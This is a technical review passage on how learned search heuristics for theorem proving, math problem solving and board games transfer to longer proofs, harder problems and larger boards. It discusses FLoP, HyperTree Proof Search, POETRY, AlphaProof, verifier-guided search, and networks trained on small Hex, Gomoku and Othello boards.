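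Subgoals do not always help. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, compared the methods again, counting every state visited, including those between subgoals. On the Rubik's Cube and sliding tiles, subgoal methods were far ahead when the training solutions came from several solvers, but the advantage disappeared when they all came from one. Adding noise to the value function reduced the success rate of best-first search to as low as zero but hardly changed that of AdaSubS. This could explain why AdaSubS transferred fairly well on INT, if value functions are less reliable on proofs longer than those in training.

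### Arithmetic from two training statements

*Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple theory of arithmetic in which every number is written as zero with 1 added repeatedly, so 3 is s(s(s(0))). One axiom is x + s(y) = s(x + y), and proving a sum means applying it repeatedly. Larger numbers lead to longer proofs with the same pattern. Proving ((8 + 5) · 8) · 5 = 520 takes more than 16,000 steps.

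The FLoP system learns a policy that picks which axiom to apply to the current goal. It trains by trial and error with a curriculum. Once it has a proof of a training statement, it practises from one step before the end, then moves the starting point back one step whenever it succeeds often enough.

Zombori and colleagues tested FLoP in three stages. The system received the training statements without proofs, so it had to find the first proofs itself. The percentages are averages over several trained models.

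| Stage | Training statements | Test statements | Proved, with curriculum | Proved, without curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 · 1 = 1 | All 1,800 sums and products of two numbers below 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | The same two and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 | 1,000 calculations with three operations on numbers below 10 | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 810 equations between two expressions containing only 0 and 1 | 1,000 equations between two expressions with numbers from 2 to 9 | 3% | 47% |

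In Stage 1, the shortest proofs of the training statements have 5 and 9 steps, while the test proofs averaged about 360. FLoP could generalize this far because Stage 1 needs only a fixed order of preference among the axioms, which, like the formula for clearing a block, works for numbers of any size. In Stage 2, the right choice of axiom also depends on the current goal. In Stage 3, it depends on how far the proof has progressed, for example on whether it is time to move from the left side of the equation to the right.

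The test also allowed many mistakes, because FLoP had 100 attempts per statement, each limited to 60 seconds and without backtracking. If a policy chooses correctly 99% of the time and any mistake makes the attempt fail, a single attempt at a 360-step proof has a 2.7% chance of success, but 100 independent attempts have a 93% chance of at least one success. A policy would need 99.98% accuracy per step to do as well in a single attempt.

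### FLoP and other provers

Zombori and colleagues compared their best FLoP models with several other systems, including rlCoP, E and Vampire. The rlCoP system builds proofs by the same rules as FLoP but chooses the steps using MCTS with a learned policy and value function. E and Vampire are conventional provers with strategies designed by people.

| Prover | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
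| FLoP | 100% | 84% | 51% |
| rlCoP | 86% | 74% | 41% |
| Vampire | 60% | 40% | 34% |
| E, single automatic strategy | 60% | 39% | 28% |
| E, several strategies in turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with rlCoP is biased in both directions. In Stages 1 and 2, rlCoP ran directly on the test statements without first learning from small ones, so it did not have to transfer from small numbers to large ones. In Stage 3, it started with what it had learned from its Stage 2 solutions. FLoP's figures, however, are for its best models. A tendency to produce longer proofs does not explain FLoP's extra proofs in Stage 3, since FLoP had the shorter proof for 298 of the 351 statements that both systems proved.

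E solved every problem when one of its strategies used the axioms for addition and multiplication as rules for simplifying expressions from left to right, which let it calculate both sides of an equation without search. When Zombori and colleagues renamed the equals sign so that E could not use its built-in methods for equality, E's success rate in Stage 1 fell to 54%. The statements are easy for a program that already contains the right procedure, so FLoP's results show how well it learned such a procedure from small examples, not that it could prove difficult theorems.

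### When the shortest proof is a shortcut

The curriculum helped in Stage 2 but almost eliminated success in Stage 3. Two equations show why. The prover can prove (1 + 1) + (2 · 2) = (0 + 2) + 4 by calculating that both sides equal 6, but it is shorter to show that 1 + 1 equals 0 + 2 and that 2 · 2 equals 4. The shorter proof works only when the parts match. In (3 + 4) + (2 · 2) = (5 + 0) + 6, both sides equal 11, but 7 is not 5 and 4 is not 6, so the prover has to calculate the totals.

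When all the numbers are 0 or 1, parts of the equation often match by chance, and FLoP's reward favours short proofs. Zombori and colleagues inspected the proofs FLoP had found and concluded that the curriculum was better at finding and learning the shortest ones, and so overfitted to shortcuts that fail on larger numbers. In Stage 2, one side of the equation is a single number, so this shortcut is probably available less often.

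Another experiment suggests that the choice of training proofs mattered more than the curriculum. When FLoP trained with a curriculum on a proof of one statement, 1 · 1 · 1 + 1 = 1 · 1 + 0 + 1, it solved 37% of the Stage 3 test. It solved only 3% with 810 statements, although the 37% comes from a single run.

A preference for short proofs can also help. In Stage 1, Zombori and colleagues trained another policy to copy given proofs. It solved 98% of the test statements when the training proofs had 5 and 9 steps, but only 52% when they had 9 and 11, because the longer versions contained useless steps that the policy copied. FLoP solved 98% even with the longer versions because it could discover the shorter proofs itself.

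The most useful training solution is therefore the one whose method still works on larger instances, which may not be the shortest, as the Spanner domain also showed. Planning systems that learn from optimal plans for small instances could pick up shortcuts in the same way.

### Language models and longer proofs in logic

Recent experiments with controlled proof length use much larger networks. *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) trained Llama models to write complete proofs and tested them at nine depths from 4 to 28. The 8-billion-parameter model generalised to deeper proofs better than the 1-billion-parameter model. With only 50 theorems at each depth, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to show precisely where performance starts to fall.

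In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated four sets of statements in propositional logic, 23 million in total. For each set, they trained language models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Some models had to write out a proof before deciding whether the statement was true or false, while others answered immediately. Proof length here includes the dead ends of the search procedure that generated the proof, so it measures how much work that procedure did, not the length of the shortest possible proof.

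Writing out the proof generally helped on the two sets with widely varied statements and relatively short proofs. On the other two, which were less varied, models that answered immediately did better. The gap reached 50 percentage points on a set based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole), which had the longest proofs. A major cause was that models writing long proofs often failed to finish.

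The test scored only the answer "true" or "false", so this result doesn't show that the models that answered immediately could find longer proofs. In one of the sets where they did better, the task amounts to checking whether a given statement appears in a list. Even when a model wrote out a proof and answered correctly, the proof was not always valid.

Tong and colleagues also studied a simpler task, in which a small network decides whether one symbol comes before another in a chain. When the network answered immediately, the longest chain it could learn grew in proportion to its width, the number of values in its internal vectors. When it first received a list of all the symbols in the chain, the longest learnable chain grew only with the square root of the width, so doubling the chain's length required a network four times as wide instead of twice as wide. In their analysis, a longer list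 makes the relevant symbol harder to pick out, even if the list contains no mistakes.

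## Language models on proofs and problems harder than their training set

Researchers can set the proof length of artificial problems but not of ordinary mathematical ones, so tests of language models on ordinary mathematics mostly compare problems by source or by a human difficulty rating. A problem rated harder may need a longer solution, an unfamiliar idea, or both.

Some systems write formal proofs. Others write solutions in ordinary language. No program can check the reasoning in these solutions, so a second model, called a verifier, estimates whether it is right.

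### How a language model searches for a formal proof

Lean, Isabelle and Metamath are programs that check formal proofs. A Lean proof consists of tactics, commands that either solve a goal or replace it with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that n + k ≤ m + k whenever n ≤ m. The tactic "induction k" replaces it with two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The prover has to solve both.

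*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) adapted MCTS to goals that split in this way. The policy is a language model that generates several candidate tactics for a goal, and the checker rejects the invalid ones. The same network is also the critic, which estimates a goal's value, the probability that the search can prove it. Each simulation follows a tactic into all of its subgoals at once, and the value of the original goal is the product of their values. If one subgoal is already solved and the critic gives the others 0.5 and 0.1, the goal gets 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

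Because the values multiply, small errors compound in proofs with many open goals. Twenty goals valued at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36, while twenty valued at 0.90 give 0.12. Tactics are text and can't all be listed, so the policy can also fail to sample the right one, and then no ranking can select it. Planning policies avoid this failure because they rank a complete list of actions.

### What the rise from 65.4% to 82.6% measures

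Lample and colleagues first trained their model on human-written proofs from a Metamath library of about 37,000 theorems, holding out 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. With up to 32 searches per theorem, the model proved 65.4% of the validation theorems. They then trained it online, so it kept searching for proofs and learning from its own searches. It worked on the validation theorems as well as the training ones, but without seeing the human proofs. By the end it had proved 82.6% of the validation theorems at least once.

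The higher figure therefore covers theorems that the system had practised on. Results on theorems it had never attempted are a better guide to transfer:

| Theorems | Practised during online training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | Yes | 65.4% | 81.2% |
| Metamath, test | No | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| miniF2F, validation | Yes | 38.5% | 58.6% |
| miniF2F, test | No | 35.3% | 41.0% |
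| Mathematical identities | Yes | At most 36% | 91.3% |

The miniF2F problems are competition-style exercises, here written in Lean. The 58.6% and 91.3% figures include every theorem proved at least once during training, while the other figures are based on up to 32 searches per theorem for Metamath and 64 for miniF2F.

On miniF2F, the system gained 20 percentage points on the problems it had practised and fewer than 6 on the others. More attempts alone do not explain the gains on practised theorems. In a smaller Metamath experiment with equal numbers of attempts, a model that stopped learning levelled off at 66%, while one that kept learning passed 74%.

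The improvement on the Metamath test set, from 61.2% to 72.4%, shows transfer to new theorems. But Lample and colleagues split the library at random, so the test proofs were probably about as long as the training proofs, and the result is little evidence about whether the model transfers to deeper problems.

The identities are a closer test of harder problems. The model first learned from theorems that a program generated at random, and soon proved all of them. The 160 identities, such as the formula for cosh(3x), were much harder and also looked different. Without further training, the model proved at most 36% of them, even with many attempts. After online training on the identities themselves, it had proved 91.3%, including one with a proof of 117 steps. The system could learn from easier identities before finding that proof, so it did not have to get there directly from the generated theorems.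 Bootstrapping solved sliding-tile puzzles in the same way.

### What the critic contributes

In smaller runs, Lample and colleagues removed the critic and let the policy alone guide the search. With eight searches per theorem, the share of Metamath test theorems proved fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. The share of identities proved fell from 78.1% to 65.6%.

When the critic was trained on labels of 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others, the system proved only 63.1% of the identities, fewer than with no critic. Many of the goals labelled 0 were provable, but the search had not finished them. Such labels are probably most misleading for goals with long proofs, which a search is least likely to finish. The better critic learned from the search's running estimates for unfinished goals.

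The choice of proofs for training the policy mattered even more. The system proved 40.6% of the identities when the policy learned from all the proofs found for each solved goal, and 78.1% when it learned only from the shortest ones. In Zombori and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, training on the shortest proofs led to shortcuts that failed on larger numbers. The results don't necessarily conflict, because such shortcuts do no harm on the theorems the system is practising.

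The Metamath results fit this explanation. When the policy learned only from proofs of the original theorems, choosing the shortest proofs added 11 percentage points on the validation theorems it had practised on and less than 3 on the test theorems.

### Predicting how many steps remain

Unlike a critic that estimates the chance of success, the 1.3-billion-parameter language model in *LeanProgress* (2025) predicts how many steps remain in a proof. To train it, George, Huang and colleagues ran an existing prover, kept the shortest proof it found for each theorem, and labelled every state in that proof with the number of steps left. Most proofs had one or two steps, so they discarded 99% of the data from proofs of up to five steps and kept all of the data from proofs of 21 steps or more.

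The table shows how well the model did when it received the previous tactics along with the current state. The last column is the average error divided by the share of wrong predictions.

| Length of proof | Exactly right | Average error, in steps | Average error when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 78.5% | 1.12 | 5 |
| 6–10 | 62.1% | 2.95 | 8 |
| 11–15 | 69.8% | 4.15 | 14 |
| 16–20 | 75.4% | 2.85 | 12 |
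| 21 or more | 78.2% | 5.05 | 23 |

The model was exactly right at about the same rate on the longest and shortest proofs, but its mistakes were far larger on the longest ones. Training covered all these lengths, so this result does not test transfer to longer proofs.

George and colleagues then used the predictions in best-first search. They started from a common method that ranks each state by the total log probability of the tactics leading to it. This total falls with every step, which puts deep states at a disadvantage. If the policy gives each correct tactic a probability of 0.8, then after eleven steps a correct path ranks below an untried first tactic with probability 0.1. A term that rewards progress can offset some of this disadvantage.

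Using log probability alone, without a value function, the search proved 41.4% of test theorems. Weighting predicted progress at 0.2 and log probability at 0.8 raised this to 45.2%, while equal weights gave 44.5%. Predicted progress alone gave 18.5%, less than half the share proved with log probability alone.

A model that predicts the exact number of remaining steps three quarters of the time can still guide best-first search poorly, because the search favors the states whose remaining steps the model underestimates most. The model was trained only on states from successful proofs, so it predicts a number of steps even for a goal that is impossible to prove. Lample and colleagues also trained their critic on goals where every tactic had failed.

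George and colleagues say their method helps particularly with longer proofs, but the pass rates above are for the whole test set, so the gain of 3.8 percentage points could come from proofs of any length.

### Proving an outline first

Another way to handle long proofs is to avoid deep searches. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) introduces POETRY, a prover for Isabelle that first searches for an outline, which states intermediate claims with the placeholder "sorry" in place of their proofs. Isabelle provisionally accepts each placeholder, so it can check that the claims together imply the theorem. POETRY then tries to prove the claims, each of which may get its own outline. If it cannot prove a claim, it looks for a different outline.

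An outline can save effort in the same way as waypoints do in Levin tree search. If the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.8, the bound for Levin tree search is about 8,600 expansions for a 26-step proof. Dividing the proof into a six-step outline and four gaps of five steps each reduces the total to about 84. The bound does not apply exactly to POETRY, because it ranks states by log probability, and the calculation assumes that the first outline is good.

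An outline can also be valid but useless. To prove a + b = b + a, the model might propose a = b. The theorem follows from it, so Isabelle accepts the outline, but a = b cannot be proved. The subgoal search that Czechowski and colleagues used on inequalities avoids this problem because it never builds on a subgoal it cannot reach, but it may pursue subgoals that turn out not to matter.

POETRY proved 42.2% of the miniF2F test problems with one search per problem. Its average success rate across benchmarks was 3.9 percentage points higher than that of a step-by-step prover with the same training data and search settings. On theorems from Isabelle's own libraries, its longest proof had 26 steps, compared with 10 for the step-by-step prover. Since the two provers differed only in how they divided up the work, the recursive method probably caused the improvement. But the longest proof is only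 one theorem, so its length doesn't show how often either prover succeeds at 10, 15 or 20 steps.

POETRY also relies on people to show where to divide a proof. Isabelle proofs are usually nested, with the proof of each claim indented below it, and POETRY learned to write outlines from human proofs split at these levels. A theorem whose proof needs an unusual intermediate claim remains difficult, even if each piece is short.

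### Training on variations of the target problem

AlphaProof continues to train while it works on a problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a system that combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, searches for proofs in Lean, and learns from those it finds. Before the 2024 Olympiad, it spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of problems of widely varying difficulty. Another model had translated these from ordinary language into Lean, while people translated the contest problems by hand.

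AlphaProof solved three of the six contest problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem, searched for proofs of them and trained on the proofs it found until it reached a full solution. Some problems took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

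Some of the variations are presumably easier than the original problem, so they can serve as intermediate steps. The learned guidance then has to transfer only from the variations to the original problem, rather than from the general training set. Feng, Gomes and Selman's curriculum for Sokoban used the same principle. The drawback is that each hard problem needs a separate round of training.

The contest result alone does not show how much of the success came from this extra training and how much from the weeks of training before it. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

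### Verifiers trained on easier problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a verifier trained on easy problems can judge ordinary-language solutions to hard ones. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained on levels 1 to 3 and tested on 500 problems from all five levels. Their verifier combined a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, with an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the final answer is correct.

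A language model wrote many complete solutions to each problem, and the verifier scored them only after they were written. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, with a weight that depended on its score. This weighted voting beat ordinary majority voting, and its advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model answered 52.5% of all test problems correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that verifiers transfer to harder problems better than the models that write the solutions.

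The solution writers also did fairly well without levels 4 and 5 in their training data, losing between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points of accuracy on the whole test set. This may be partly because both writers and verifiers started from Llemma, a language model already trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Only the last stage of training was restricted to levels 1 to 3, so this is a weaker test of transfer than the planning experiments, where networks start with no knowledge of the domain.

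Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using a process reward model to supply the reward. The table shows accuracy with one answer per problem.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with the verifier's scores added | 45.4% | 14.9% |

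Their totals imply that the test set has about 238 problems at levels 1 to 3 and 262 at levels 4 and 5. The model therefore solved about 41 more easy problems in the bottom row than in the top row, but only seven more hard ones. With different training data and a different learning algorithm, adding hard problems to the training set lowered accuracy at levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. The voting results are the main evidence for transfer to harder problems.

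Results on programming problems were similar. A verifier trained on introductory problems chose among several candidate programs. For the 34-billion-parameter model, choosing from 16 programs instead of one raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition problems, the average share of tests passed was 10.5% with four programs to choose from and 10.0% with 16.

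### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

A verifier's scores can also be used to select which unfinished solutions to continue. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares this approach, in the form of beam search, with repeated sampling. In beam search, a language model writes eight continuations of each of b partial solutions at every step, and the verifier selects b to keep. In repeated sampling, the model writes b complete solutions independently, without a verifier. Each method solves a problem if at least one of its b final answers is correct.

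Yu and colleagues used DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write solutions, and two kinds of verifier: an outcome value model that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and a process reward model that estimates whether each step is correct. The table gives the difference in coverage between guided search and repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points.

| Test problems | Outcome, b = 1 | Outcome, b = 32 | Process, b = 1 | Process, b = 32 |
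|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search beat repeated sampling at every difficulty level with a single solution but did worse at every level with 32, usually by a wider margin on harder problems. On MATH as a whole, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome model at four solutions.

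The comparison favors guided search, which writes about eight times as much text for every solution it completes. If both methods used the same amount of compute, guided search's early lead would be smaller and repeated sampling would overtake it sooner.

Search falls behind repeated sampling because the verifier sometimes discards every partial solution that could still have led to a correct answer. Suppose a solution involves five rounds of selection, and in each round the verifier keeps at least one good partial solution with probability 0.9. The search then succeeds at most 59% of the time. Generating more candidates does not raise this limit unless it improves the verifier's choices. Repeated sampling has no such limit. If each independent solution is correct with probability 0.1, nine of them include a correct one 61% of the time, and 32 do so 97% of the time. A longer solution lowers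 the limit on search, to 35% for ten rounds, but it also makes each independent solution less likely to be correct.

Yu and colleagues found support for this account by completing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures of guided search with the outcome model, the cause was that the verifier had discarded all the good candidates. In the rest, the language model had produced none. As the number of candidates in the first round increased towards 256, more problems had at least one good candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one barely rose and sometimes fell. More candidates give the verifier more chances to overrate a bad one, just as a larger frontier does in best-first search.

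Poor transfer explains only part of the loss. With the outcome model and 32 solutions, the deficit grew by 21 percentage points between level 1 and level 5 when all levels were in the training data. Leaving level 5 out of training added another 9 points with the outcome model, but only 1 with the process model. Leaving out level 4 added 6.5 points with the outcome model, even though the harder level 5 remained in training. Each omission also removed about a quarter of the training problems, so some of the extra loss may come from having less data.

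Yu and colleagues found that choosing candidates more randomly helped. Their search kept eight of 64 candidates, drawn at random with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn. In the most random setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. On level 5 problems absent from training, this setting kept at least one good candidate 11.2 percentage points more often than taking the eight highest scores. The top eight may well share a feature that the verifier overrates. If a quarter of the candidates are good, eight chosen completely at random include a good one 90% of the time. But random choice does not raise the share of good candidates from one step to the next, so this result does not mean that a full search would work as well without a verifier.

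Another experiment helps reconcile these results with the success of weighted voting. Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution once and had the verifier score the completed version instead. This improved the selections on every benchmark, by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points, so verifiers seem to judge complete solutions better than partial ones. Sun and colleagues' verifier judged only complete solutions, and a low score reduced the weight of a solution's vote without removing it.

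The two papers also measure different things. Repeated sampling counts as correct if any of its 32 solutions has the right answer, but someone who doesn't know the answer still has to pick one. In formal proving, the checker identifies a correct proof automatically, so this measure, called coverage, is the one that matters, and plain sampling is a strong competitor.

Yu and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models and did not vary the size of the verifier or its training set. They note that increasing either might reduce these mistakes. Their search also never returns to a discarded candidate, whereas best-first search and MCTS can.

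### Proofs of open problems

Language models have since gone far beyond competition mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how strongly waves can focus. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's model produced the proof on October 18, and a Lean version was ready the next day. The key to the proof is a new auxiliary differential equation, the kind of idea that a value function can rank only after it has been proposed.

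OpenAI has published more about how it obtained an earlier set of results. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released results on hundreds of open problems and attributed them to an internal frontier model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from one prompt to one agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that ten of the proofs come with their prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts. They estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) supplied walkthroughs of the reasoning for ten other results, released in August.

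A single agent can search by trying one approach in its own text, abandoning it and trying another. But the prompts, costs and summaries of attempts do not show whether a separate value function or verifier ranked the partial proofs, during the model's training or while it worked. The details of the October 6 results also may not apply to the local smoothing proof. Crediting any of these proofs to a learned search heuristic would be a guess.

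The results show that models can solve problems that had no existing solution to learn from, but they are less informative about how success changes with depth. Leech and colleagues report that the October 6 release covers 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, with 63% of the 372 fully solved. The fully solved problems are about 6% of those attempted. Calculating a success rate by proof length would also require proof lengths for the problems without a full solution, and nobody knows how long the shortest proof is for a problem that is still open.

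## Board games: networks trained on small boards and played on large ones

Many board games have the same rules on boards of any size, so researchers can train a network on a small board and test it on a large one. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. On a 7×7 board, the first player has 49 possible opening moves, a game lasts at most 49 moves, and a winning chain needs at least seven stones. On a 19×19 board, there are 361 possible opening moves, a game can last up to 361 moves, and a winning chain needs at least 19 stones.

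A larger board therefore raises both the branching factor and the depth. The value still lies between −1 and +1, but the network has to judge positions unlike any in its training. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that AlphaZero networks trained on Connect Four had the smallest value errors on the positions they met most often in training, even though a conventional solver took longest to evaluate those positions. The board size was fixed, so this doesn't test transfer, but it suggests that unfamiliarity can reduce a network's accuracy more than difficulty does.

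### How a network accepts a larger board

AlphaZero's original networks end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every cell and so work on only one board size. A convolutional layer computes each cell's new values from the 3×3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere. A fully convolutional network uses such layers for the policy too, giving one or more scores per cell. To compute the value, it averages over the whole board (global pooling), so the final layers receive the same number of inputs at any board size. According to *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025), the Go program KataGo uses this method to play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 with one network.

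Each 3×3 convolutional layer carries information one cell further, so after L layers a cell's values depend on a window 2L + 1 cells wide, called the network's field of view. With three layers the window is 7×7, so on a 19×19 Hex board no cell has information about both ends of a chain that crosses the board. Global pooling doesn't fully solve this, because an average over the board can reflect how many gaps there are but not which chain they break.

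Eighteen layers are enough for information to cross a 19×19 board. But on a 7×7 board it never has to travel more than six cells, so a deep network trained there may not learn to pass information any farther.

Graph neural networks and transformers have other ways to connect distant cells. The GNN in *Train on Small, Play the Large* (Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv, 2021) has only three rounds of message passing between neighbouring cells, but an extra node linked to every cell lets any two cells exchange information in two rounds. In Fujita's transformers, every cell exchanges information directly with every other. These networks learn a grid of position vectors, one for each cell, and the program stretches the grid to fit a new board. Neighbouring cells on a larger board then have more similar position vectors than in training, which could distort a pattern such as four in a row.

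### Win rates depend on the opponent

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, trained a separate network for 20 hours on each of several board sizes in a range of games. They then had each network play on the other sizes, without further training, against networks trained on those sizes. Both players used MCTS with 800 simulations per move, and each pairing played 300 games. The table shows the transferred network's win rate before and after another 20 hours of training on the new board.

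| Game and range of boards | Smallest to largest | After more training | Second largest to largest | Largest to smallest | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 7×7 to 19×19 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Diagonal Hex, 7×7 to 19×19 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 54% |
| Konane, 6×6 to 12×12 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 52% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 to 19×19 | 19% | 78% | 66% | 20% | 56% |
| Breakthrough, 6×6 to 10×10 | 7% | 99% | 77% | 1% | 52% |
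| Yavalath, 3×3 to 8×8 | 0% | 71% | 53% | 8% | 45% |

(Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections. Gomoku players try to get five stones in a row, and Yavalath is a related game. Konane is a game of jumping captures, and Breakthrough is a race across the board.)

Many of the high win rates probably reflect weak opponents. The Hex network trained on 7×7 won 38% of its games on 9×9, 15% on 11×11, 77% on 13×13 and 92% on 19×19. Its play is unlikely to have improved between 11×11 and 19×19. The opponents all trained for 20 hours, but games on large boards are longer and slower to compute, so the large-board networks learned from less data. The network trained on 13×13 lost every game on its own board size to the networks trained on 9×9 and 11×11.

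Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is an even clearer example of a high win rate against a weak opponent. A network trained on Minishogi, the 5×5 version, won 97% of its games on the full 9×9 board against a network trained on Shogi itself. But that opponent had evidently learned very little Shogi, because a network trained on Hasami Shogi, a different game with only one type of piece, won 53% against it.

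The Gomoku results are a more believable measure of transfer. The win rate of the network trained on 9×9 boards fell steadily, from 44% on 13×13 to 32% on 15×15 and 19% on 19×19, while the network trained on 13×13 boards still won 62% on 19×19. Guidance therefore transferred better when the change in board size was smaller, even though the opponents on large boards were probably weaker here too.

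These networks have ten blocks of six convolutional layers, which give every cell a receptive field that covers an entire 19×19 board. A limited receptive field therefore can't explain their failures.

Changing the kind of game lowered win rates more than changing the board size. Networks trained on ordinary Hex won no games of Misère Hex, where connecting your sides loses, and networks trained on Misère Hex won no games of ordinary Hex. In Breakthrough, networks moved between square and hexagonal boards won at most 3% of their games.

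Further training removed most of the failures, but some of the gain may come from the extra time, since the transferred networks had then trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20. On the smallest boards, the results after further training are mostly close to 50%, possibly because both networks already played about as well as such a small board allows. In Diagonal Hex, however, the 19×19 network still won no games on 11×11 after its second 20 hours of training.

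### Playing against a fixed rule

A fixed-rule opponent makes it easier to compare board sizes because it needs no training. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv used a greedy player that picks each move by a hand-written tactical score. They trained their GNN on Othello boards from 5×5 to 8×8 and Gomoku boards from 5×5 to 9×9, then tested it on boards of up to 20×20. Every player used MCTS, with 100 simulations per move for the GNN. During play, the program also ran the GNN on random parts of the board and combined the resulting policies with the one for the full board.

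The table shows average scores against the greedy player, where a draw counts as half a win. Each player had trained for about three days.

| Player | Othello, 16×16 | Gomoku, 17×17 |
|---|---|---|
| GNN trained on small boards | 85% | 80% |
| The same, full board only | 78% | 73% |
| GNN trained on the large board | 32% | 34% |
| AlphaZero trained on the large board | 44% | 43% |

Three days of training were much better spent on small boards than on large ones. The GNN trained on small boards won over 75% of its games against the greedy player at every size tested, and in Othello it did best on a size it had not been trained on. These win rates are better evidence of transfer than win rates against another network, although the greedy player's strength may also vary with board size.

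Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also gave AlphaZero about ten times as much training on the large boards. Against this opponent, the small-board GNN scored 54% in Othello on 16×16 and 84% on 20×20. In Gomoku it won every game on 17×17 and 19×19. In Go, after three days of training on boards up to 9×9, it won about 68% of its games on 9×9 and 77.5% on 15×15, but the 15×15 opponent had trained for ten days and the 9×9 opponent for 20. The scores probably rise with board size because the opponents are weaker again.

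Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv also tested a player with a strictly local view, which ran a small convolutional network on every small window of the board and averaged the policies. Against the AlphaZero player with extra training, it scored 10% in Othello on a 16×16 board and 74% in Gomoku on a 17×17 board. They conclude that local structure is more useful in Gomoku, which is plausible because five stones in a row fit in a small window, while one Othello move can flip stones all the way across the board.

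The quality of the opponents could also explain some of this difference. The researchers report that the AlphaZero player for 19×19 Gomoku did badly against all their players, including the local one. In their tests against simple opponents, players that couldn't see the full board lost more strength on larger boards than those that could.

### How much of the strength comes from search

Search alone can't explain the results of the GNN trained on the small board, because the GNN trained on the large board used the same search and scored less than half as much. But none of these experiments tested a small-board network without search, so they don't show how good its policy is by itself.

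Fujita comes closest to separating the two by including MCTS players without a network, which evaluate positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The small and large boards were 5×4 and 7×6 for Connect 4, 6×6 and 9×9 for Gomoku, and 6×6 and 8×8 for Othello. The table shows Elo ratings on the large boards. A player rated 100 points above another should score about 64% against it, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

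| Player | Connect 4 | Gomoku | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the large board | 1,846 | 1,966 | 2,017 |
| Transformer trained on the small board | 1,202 | 1,553 | 1,482 |
| MCTS without a network, 400 simulations | 1,516 | 1,161 | 1,373 |
| MCTS without a network, 100 simulations | 1,278 | 1,229 | 1,194 |

The transformers used 400 simulations per move in Gomoku and Othello, as did the stronger MCTS player. The small-board network therefore improved the search by 392 rating points in Gomoku and 109 in Othello. In Connect 4, the network used 200 simulations and was still rated below MCTS with 100, so its guidance was probably no better than random play-outs, and perhaps worse.

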